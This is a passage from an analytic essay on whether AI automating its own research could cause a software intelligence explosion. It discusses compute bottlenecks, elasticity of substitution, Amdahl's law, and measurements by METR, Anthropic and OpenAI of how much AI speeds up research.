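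In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback loop strengthens and then weakens. At the start, a is 3, half of the potential gain reaches the next system and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. As AI improves, more of the gain reaches the next system and R climbs to about 1.06, even though progress is getting harder. By the time AI reaches human level, nearly all of the gain gets through, but σ has doubled to 4 and R is back at about 0.74. Someone who measured R only at those two points would see almost no change, although the feedback had brought human-level AI forward by about 11 years. A scientific breakthrough could then create new room for improvement and push R above 1 again.

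Three of Burtsev's other scenarios differ from this one only in the value of a. When a is 0.5, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 53 years, and when a is 15, it takes less than six months. He says no existing evidence directly establishes the value of a or how quickly progress gets harder.

Eth and Davidson agree that the return to research must eventually fall, because physics limits what any fixed stock of chips can do, but they see no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability. The earlier AI automates its own research, the more room for improvement should remain, so they think early automation makes a software intelligence explosion more likely.

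## Whether a shortage of computing power would slow automated research

Much of the case for a software intelligence explosion depends on whether Eth and Davidson cut their estimate of the return to research by the right amount to account for a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a company with a thousand researchers gets AI that can do the work of a million, but has no more chips for experiments than before. Research might speed up almost a thousandfold if the AI researchers can learn far more from each chip, or hardly at all if they spend their time waiting to use the same chips.

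Experiments already take up a large share of companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI evidently thinks experiments are worth a lot of money, but its spending doesn't show whether cleverer researchers could need fewer of them.

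### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a firm with a σ of 2 will use about 20 per cent more compute per researcher, and a firm with a σ of 0.5 only about 5 per cent more. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

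Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. In this example, γ is a half and K and L both start at 1, so effort is also 1. L then rises to 1,000 while K stays at 1.

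- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, its average with 1 is 16.3, and squaring that gives 266 times the original effort.
- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The average of 1 and 1/1,000 is just over a half, and its inverse is just under 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
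| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Elasticities of substitution between labour and computing power of 0.83 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in practice. But with a million times the labour and the same computing power, research effort would rise 24-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 1,000-fold at an elasticity of 1.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, no matter how many researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms got better. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

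A σ of 1 removes the ceiling, but chips still matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies goes on compute. That gives labour an exponent of a third, so a thousand times the labour with the same chips gives ten times the research effort. They conclude that a fixed stock of chips would cut every estimate of the return to research to a third of its value, which puts all their own estimates below the 1 needed for an explosion. The same cut would turn Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

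### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could estimate how much more of it companies used per employee in response.

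When compute is measured as raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When it is measured as the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that a company could afford, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

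The estimates disagree because they use different prices. Wages took a shrinking share of companies' spending. If companies were buying compute, which was getting cheaper, they were switching from labor to the cheaper input. If they were buying experiments near the frontier, which got more expensive as models grew, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

The data on research compute are also weak, because companies don't publish how much they use. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments stays constant, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training runs that year, although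 part of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from Epoch AI's narrower definition of training.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their estimates. The data on raw compute are better, but if the estimate based on them were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still described the findings as inconclusive in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves a full account of compute to future research.

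### Why past growth says so little

Better records from the same years might not help much, because staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues' calibration assumes. In the formula above, tripling both labour and compute triples research effort whatever the value of σ, so a history in which both tripled every year would fit every row of the table equally well. The rows' predictions differ only when one input grows much faster than the other.

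Nobody has yet watched a leading company do research for years on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Whitfill and Wu tried to get around the lack of a fixed-stock case by using prices, but relative prices also moved mostly in one direction, so their effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

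Some people think that even a perfect record of human research would be the wrong evidence. A commenter on the online post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* argued that AI might scale up something people never could, such as the ability to reach good designs from very few experiments. Measuring the past would then be like studying the years before COVID-19 to learn how fast the virus spreads. The post's author replied that the first automated researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so human data should be some evidence about the early part of a takeoff. That seems right, but the dispute is mostly about the later stages.

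### Improvements that pay off only at scale

The shortage might also affect which discoveries are worth making. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each improvement saved. The improvements they tested gave a total gain of less than tenfold, or less than a hundredfold when they added estimates from other studies.

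They then trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between making models bigger and training them on more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. With smaller improvements included, their total is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that comes from the transformer and the better rule, both of which become more valuable as training runs grow.

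These are long extrapolations. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they say better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also leave out reinforcement learning and training models to reason at length, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may really come from having more chips. As modern models are made larger each year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year even if nobody improves the design, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't rise at all. Forecasters who assume that efficiency would keep tripling on a fixed stock of chips may therefore be counting gains that depend on the stock growing.

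Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a toy model. Researchers usually assume that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. The toy model replaces this with:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10 and A is 2, so C is 20. Raising A to 10 raises C to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 100, whereas the usual formula would give 10,000. If the company then triples its chips, raising T to 30, C rises to 30 × 30 = 900, because the company can now use more of what it had already discovered. Under these assumptions, a million automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and gain almost nothing from them until the company got more chips.

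Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt the toy model. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If chips stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more from small runs, as academic groups do today. There is some evidence that such methods exist. Better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, about 700-fold since then, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, although GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. That is much faster than the twentyfold gain over a decade that Gundlach and colleagues suggest for the very smallest runs.

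### Ways round the shortage

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the bottleneck argument. Critics at Epoch AI had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, which implies that progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. Davidson objects that the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two in those studies, while automated research would change it by many thousands. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise in days.

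He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and thinks the ceiling is probably above thirty times. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. Other researchers, interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, were more cautious. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

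The most obvious way to save chips is to run smaller experiments. This works if the results carry over to large runs, and the record is mixed. The transformer's advantage widened visibly even among the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the trend could have been used to predict that it would do well at scale. But the rule for dividing compute that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 was wrong partly because they derived it from models that were too small. Interviewees in Forethought's fuller account also said that some new algorithms work only at large scale, and a small test would wrongly reject those.

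Davidson's best historical argument is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. That number has fallen because, for a decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth of the training runs themselves produced much of the algorithmic progress, which weakens the argument.

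If small experiments were enough, companies with few chips should be able to keep up with their rivals, especially since they can copy them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. That counts against the idea that a company can skip the experiments once another company has done them.

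Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Davidson cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Measured gains are much smaller so far. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that plans which ideas to pursue before testing them. On six tasks with equal budgets, it got comparable or better results from 112 research attempts than a system without this planning got from 158, or about 1.4 times as much from each attempt. The budgets limited computing for running the AI, not for its experiments.

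*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to the question. An AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, a separate coding agent runs the experiments, and the whole project gets 40 hours on a single chip, so good choices have to make up for scarce computing power. To learn how far skill can replace chips, though, you would want to know how much less computing power a better researcher needs to reach the same score.

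The last reply is that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of a given quality and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles even if they are strong complements. This is the strongest of the three replies, but it fails if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Suppose a test must use 1 per cent of the compute of a full training run. A company that could run a hundred such tests before the improvement can still run only a hundred afterwards, though each now produces a better model.

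AI agents have also struggled to sustain such gains. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The experiments were small, so the agents seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of chips.

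Davidson leaves the objection open. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He expects a shortage of chips to matter little at first and perhaps a great deal later. Even at his lower limit, a σ of 0.83, the table above shows that a thousand times the labour yields only a third as much effort as it would at a σ of 1, so the shortage might not take long to matter.

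### Experiments that could measure it

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data, and propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improved the algorithms. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They also want to separate the effects of better algorithms and better training data, since an intelligence explosion looks less likely if most gains come from data. They admit that only a few companies could afford tests at the scale of the largest models. One reader doubted the whole approach and suggested studying specific obstacles to automation, such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

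Gundlach and colleagues have since carried out part of the programme, at small scale, by comparing how different designs improve with size. The randomised trial is still missing. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed it among the data they would like AI companies to produce, noted that it would be expensive, and suggested using AI labour instead of people. A still cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

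Doubling labour is probably too small a change to reveal σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on the two, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1, and 46 per cent if it is 2. Few companies could measure research progress precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, the same three values of σ give about 2, 10 and 30 times the effort, which would be easy to tell apart.

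A company could run a trial in which some teams get a hundred times as many AI agents but no more chips for experiments, whereas no company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial. The agents would still work under human direction, so a disappointing result could mean that the teams had run short of human attention instead of chips.

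## Whether human researchers would remain necessary

Researchers may always have to wait for chips, but AI could make human attention unnecessary. The case for a software intelligence explosion assumes full automation. If AI keeps failing at a few steps, people will stay involved, and the pace of progress will depend on how much work those steps involve and how fast people can do it.

### Four pictures of automation

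Toner and colleagues noticed that participants in CSET's workshop often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently, so they sketched four possibilities. Two were discussed earlier: the "explosion", in which the gains from automation compound, and the "fizzle", in which they are too small to compound for long. In both, people end up doing little of the research, so the outcome depends on the return to research and the supply of chips.

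People stay involved in the other two scenarios. Under "Amdahl's law", AI writes the code and runs the experiments but never learns some jobs, such as inventing a new research programme, and those jobs limit how fast research goes. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Research might then move very fast with people still central to it.

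Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster. For research, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI takes over 80 per cent of a 100-day project and finishes its part instantly, people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes five times as fast.

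| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI works instantly | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating 99 per cent of research instead of 95 per cent raises the limit on research speed fivefold, the same gain as automating the first 80 per cent. People would still be necessary at 99 per cent, but a year's research would take less than four days. The need for people therefore doesn't make a takeoff gradual unless their share of the work stays large.

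The right-hand column supports Christiano's expectation that little will change when the last person drops out, because going from 99 to 100 per cent automation raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. If AI works instantly, the same step removes the limit on the speed-up. Which column is closer to the truth depends partly on the supply of chips, since an AI that has to wait for experiments can't do its share instantly.

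Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, while the expanding-pie argument allows the list to grow. Suppose AI takes over 80 hours of a 100-hour project, and the faster pace creates 30 hours of new work that only people can do, such as checking many more results. The project now takes 50 hours, so the speed-up is 2 instead of 5. AI could keep taking over work for years without making people any less necessary.

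Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review of code became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of it, and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Scientists outside AI describe similar problems in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 600 of them. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and needed a lot of help checking AI's output.

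Neither finding shows that the new work will stay with people. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and a retrospective test suggested these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past website failures. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say AI will soon take over checking too.

### Easy improvements and hard ones

AI might also leave people with the hard improvements after it has found the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an algorithm to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can eventually reach every apple, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the low ones. Their equation is:

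share of apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the money spent on people and on AI agents, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1. After one unit of spending, agents alone would leave 75 per cent of the apples and people alone 90 per cent. After five units, each would leave about 60 per cent. After ten, agents would still leave 60 per cent, having picked nearly everything within reach, while people would leave 37 per cent. The best plan is to spend about 1.8 units on agents and everything after that on people.

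From then on, people improve the algorithm at the same proportional rate as before the agents arrived, so the agents provide a one-time gain. Most models of automated research instead predict a lasting acceleration, because they assume either that AI makes every researcher faster or that it can replace researchers entirely.

Better agents can find harder improvements, so each new generation of AI would bring another one-off gain. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and each human discovery creates new easy improvements. Their model allows an explosion if the improvements each generation finds increase the next generation's ability by more than the previous increase, which requires enough easy improvements to be left. They call this part of the model a proof of concept.

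Their evidence comes largely from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. The contributions that AI systems helped with each cut the time by about 1 per cent and used standard tricks, such as replacing a slow loop with a faster library function. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work for two days on improving a small model's training. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 worked, and together these improved training speed by about 11 per cent.

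Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that, as of March 2026, an agent could find improvements worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. Running the agent twice wouldn't find twice as much. In METR's NanoGPT test, which fits this pattern, the agents' progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept making progress.

It is harder to say how fast the range of things agents can do is growing. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how much the starting code can be improved, so the test may simply use code that is easy to speed up.

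### How much AI speeds up research now

The cleanest measurement, and one of the oldest, is a trial from early 2025 in which METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The slowdown was partly due to their inexperience with AI tools, which have improved a great deal since.

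METR's repeat of the experiment, which produced the estimate of 1.04 to 1.2, was difficult to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own uplift at around 2 on average. It is unclear how much to trust these self-reports, because the programmers in the original trial were wrong about whether AI helped them.

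The fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also comes from self-reports. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as providing little evidence because of its sample size and its coarse questions and their framing.

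According to Anthropic's code records, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

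Kwa estimates how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code, assuming they used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, even instant coding could only double research output and the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean that either much of it is unnecessary or researchers can substitute extra code for other work. On a standard assumption about how easily they can do so, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

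The estimate would be lower if programmers using AI write longer code for the same job. In METR's trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. His best guess is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

When each researcher's output rises by some factor (the uplift), research speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs chips. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed-up is roughly the uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 about 2.1 times as fast.

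Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. Its later models may have come closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's October assessment implies, as calculated earlier, an AI speed-up of about 1.7.

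That matches Kwa's central guess, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because METR compared October with a year earlier, when AI was already helping, while Kwa compared the present with a world without AI. Greenblatt's exponent is also only a rough judgement.

### What the companies count

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its research AI does. It rates each piece of work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. This is level 4, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area by August. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and, according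 to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26 per cent share of research work instantly and without supervision, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the total effect could be much larger, but the index doesn't measure how much time that help saves.

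OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the term as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

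OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published on 18 November with the same main title, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of requests to launch one, and 25 per cent of requests to write the software that runs finished models.

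OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could account for part of the measured improvement. If researchers learned to avoid requests that usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The success rate would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started trusting them with harder work.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. These answers give another rough estimate of AI's contribution. If output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, as Greenblatt suggests, losing 40 per cent of the staff cuts output to about 76 per cent of its previous level. The agents would have to make the team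 about 1.3 times as productive to compensate. The answer about compute implies a factor of only 1.2. Both figures are well below 1.7. However, the questions were hypothetical, and some staff may have imagined falling back on older agents rather than none.

### Choosing what to try

AI has helped least with deciding what to work on. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or for strategy and leadership.

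Anthropic has since tested something close to them. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025.

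Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had done badly, so a model could win most of them without having better judgement overall. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview did no better than 20 per cent when the researcher had chosen well, at least two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to resemble the bad ones for it to make the better choice more than half the time overall.

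Claude has done much better on a problem with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a question from AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

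Anthropic says that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still falls well short of people's, in both engineering and research.

OpenAI's account of its own models shows more directly who has the ideas. Its researchers attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), this began to change with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November report. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

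One of these researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close checking.

### More activity and the pace of progress

Most of the companies' figures measure how much AI does, and only a few measure what the research achieves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much of real research AI has automated or what follows from it. It proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Tom's Hardware quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling Anthropic's June publication a "bait and switch", because it showed people coding faster with AI, not AI improving itself. The article adds that Anthropic didn't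 separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra compute, extra data and human research.

OpenAI publishes one measure of results, based on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. By comparison, the time OpenAI's agents spent working for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October.

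A gradualist can take this as evidence that most of the extra activity achieves little, or that some other step now limits progress. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that research done in October will mostly improve models released the following year. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may also have prevented a slowdown that would otherwise have shown up in the index. Both readings are reasonable, and comparing two versions of an index over different periods is too crude to decide between them.

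The success rates are just as ambiguous. If the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks keep improving as fast as they did from March to October, agents will complete 71 per cent of them unaided by May 2027, 87 per cent by December 2027 and 95 per cent by July 2028. A research project consists of many such tasks. If a project needs twenty and one failure ruins it, agents that succeed 46 per cent of the time will practically never finish. At 90 per cent they would finish 12 per cent of projects, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so this calculation underestimates them, but steady gains on single tasks could still lead to a fairly sudden gain on whole projects.

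A fast takeoff might begin with agents going, within a year or so, from needing constant rescue to finishing projects. A gradualist would object to extending the trend at all, because it is based on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and an agent that can monitor any training run may still be unable to decide which run is worth starting. High-level planning is only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, so there is very little evidence yet of how good they would be at it.

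## What may change once AI passes human level

In everything OpenAI and Anthropic have reported about their agents, the AI still falls short of people at much of the job. Those who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a gradual one disagree most about what happens once AI surpasses people. No AI that surpasses people in most fields exists to study, so both sides have to guess how much difference the extra ability would make.

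AI researchers run into the same difficulty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of them expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous AI developer, but their predictions diverged after that point. A scientist at one leading company compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which nobody outside can see. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are weak evidence about the whole profession. But Toner and colleagues report that participants in CSET's workshop were also divided over whether AI could far exceed human experts at tasks such as business strategy.

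### What greater intelligence would buy

Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap between an ordinary adult and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. All human brains share one basic design and run on about 20 watts, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of useful intelligence lay just above the smartest person. According to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, forecasting how much AI will contribute to its own development requires estimating how intelligence translates into productivity, which is much harder than judging whether smarter minds are possible.

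Some games leave much more room than others for play above human level. The highest chess rating any person has achieved is 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600. The two figures come from separate pools of players, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 700 points would leave the weaker player with an expected score of under 2 per cent. Chess does seem to have a ceiling, because the best programs mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position, but it is far above the best people. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play perfectly, and even a much more intelligent opponent cannot beat perfect play.

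The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has an upper limit not far above human level. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements hardly matter. He accepts that individual people haven't quite reached the bound. If he is right, that seriously weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which relies most on the quality of minds. It matters less for Eth and Davidson's, because millions of fast copies could transform research even if none was much cleverer than the best human.

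A different objection is that many problems are held up by a lack of experiments, data or time rather than a lack of thought. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the "marginal returns to intelligence" in a field depend on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a new drug needs two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and clinical trials. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would cut the total from ten years to 8.2. Thinking a thousand times as fast would save only about ten more weeks.

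Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If a smarter AI could choose drugs that succeeded half the time, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. The two sides disagree about how far this can go, as they do about whether smarter researchers could manage with fewer chips.

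Estimates of growth in computing power don't settle whether takeoff would be fast or gradual. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Over those three years, capability would rise by three equal steps if each step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, but a thousandfold if it rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think nobody can say definitively which is closer to the truth. They also warn that AI far above human level wouldn't be omnipotent and, for example, might not be able to cure ageing.

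### What mathematics shows

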